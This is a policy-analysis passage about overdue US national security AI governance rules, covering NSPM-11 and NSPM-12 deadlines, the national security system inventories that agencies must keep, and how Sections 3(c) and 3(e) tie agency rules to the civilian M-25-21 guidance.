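As of early December 2026, nothing public showed that officials had finished the governance policy for national security systems, the classified annex or the standard testing methods. The policy and the annex had been due three months earlier, and the testing methods two months earlier. Officials may have finished all three without the public knowing, because the annex is secret and the testing methods were to go to two White House officials for review before any publication.

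The lack of public information about the governance policy is more telling, because every agency that runs a national security system has to follow it, and so do many contractors. The Committee on National Security Systems, which shared responsibility for the policy with OMB, also had other work at the time. On 12 June, a week after NSPM-11, Trump signed NSPM-12, which changed the committee's structure and its rules on cybersecurity. According to the National Law Review, the committee had until 12 July to revise its operating procedures, and agencies had until 11 August to update their incident response plans.

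NSPM-12 also requires agencies to keep an inventory of their national security systems and make it available to the director of the NSA. This could help someone find out where AI is running. It does not replace the Framework's inventory of high-impact uses, because a list of systems doesn't show what each one is used for, such as ranking employees by how likely they are to leak secrets.

Section 3(e) requires agencies to revise their own rules only after the new guidance comes out, so if the guidance is late, they can leave the old rules in place for longer. The duty to end contracts with uncooperative suppliers doesn't depend on the guidance and applied from the day of the signing.

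When the policy appears, it could restore much of what the repeal removed. Section 3(c) requires the committee and OMB to match the civilian rules in M-25-21 as far as appropriate, and those rules require testing before deployment and published waivers for high-impact AI. The section also calls for "reporting requirements" but does not specify whether the reports will be public.
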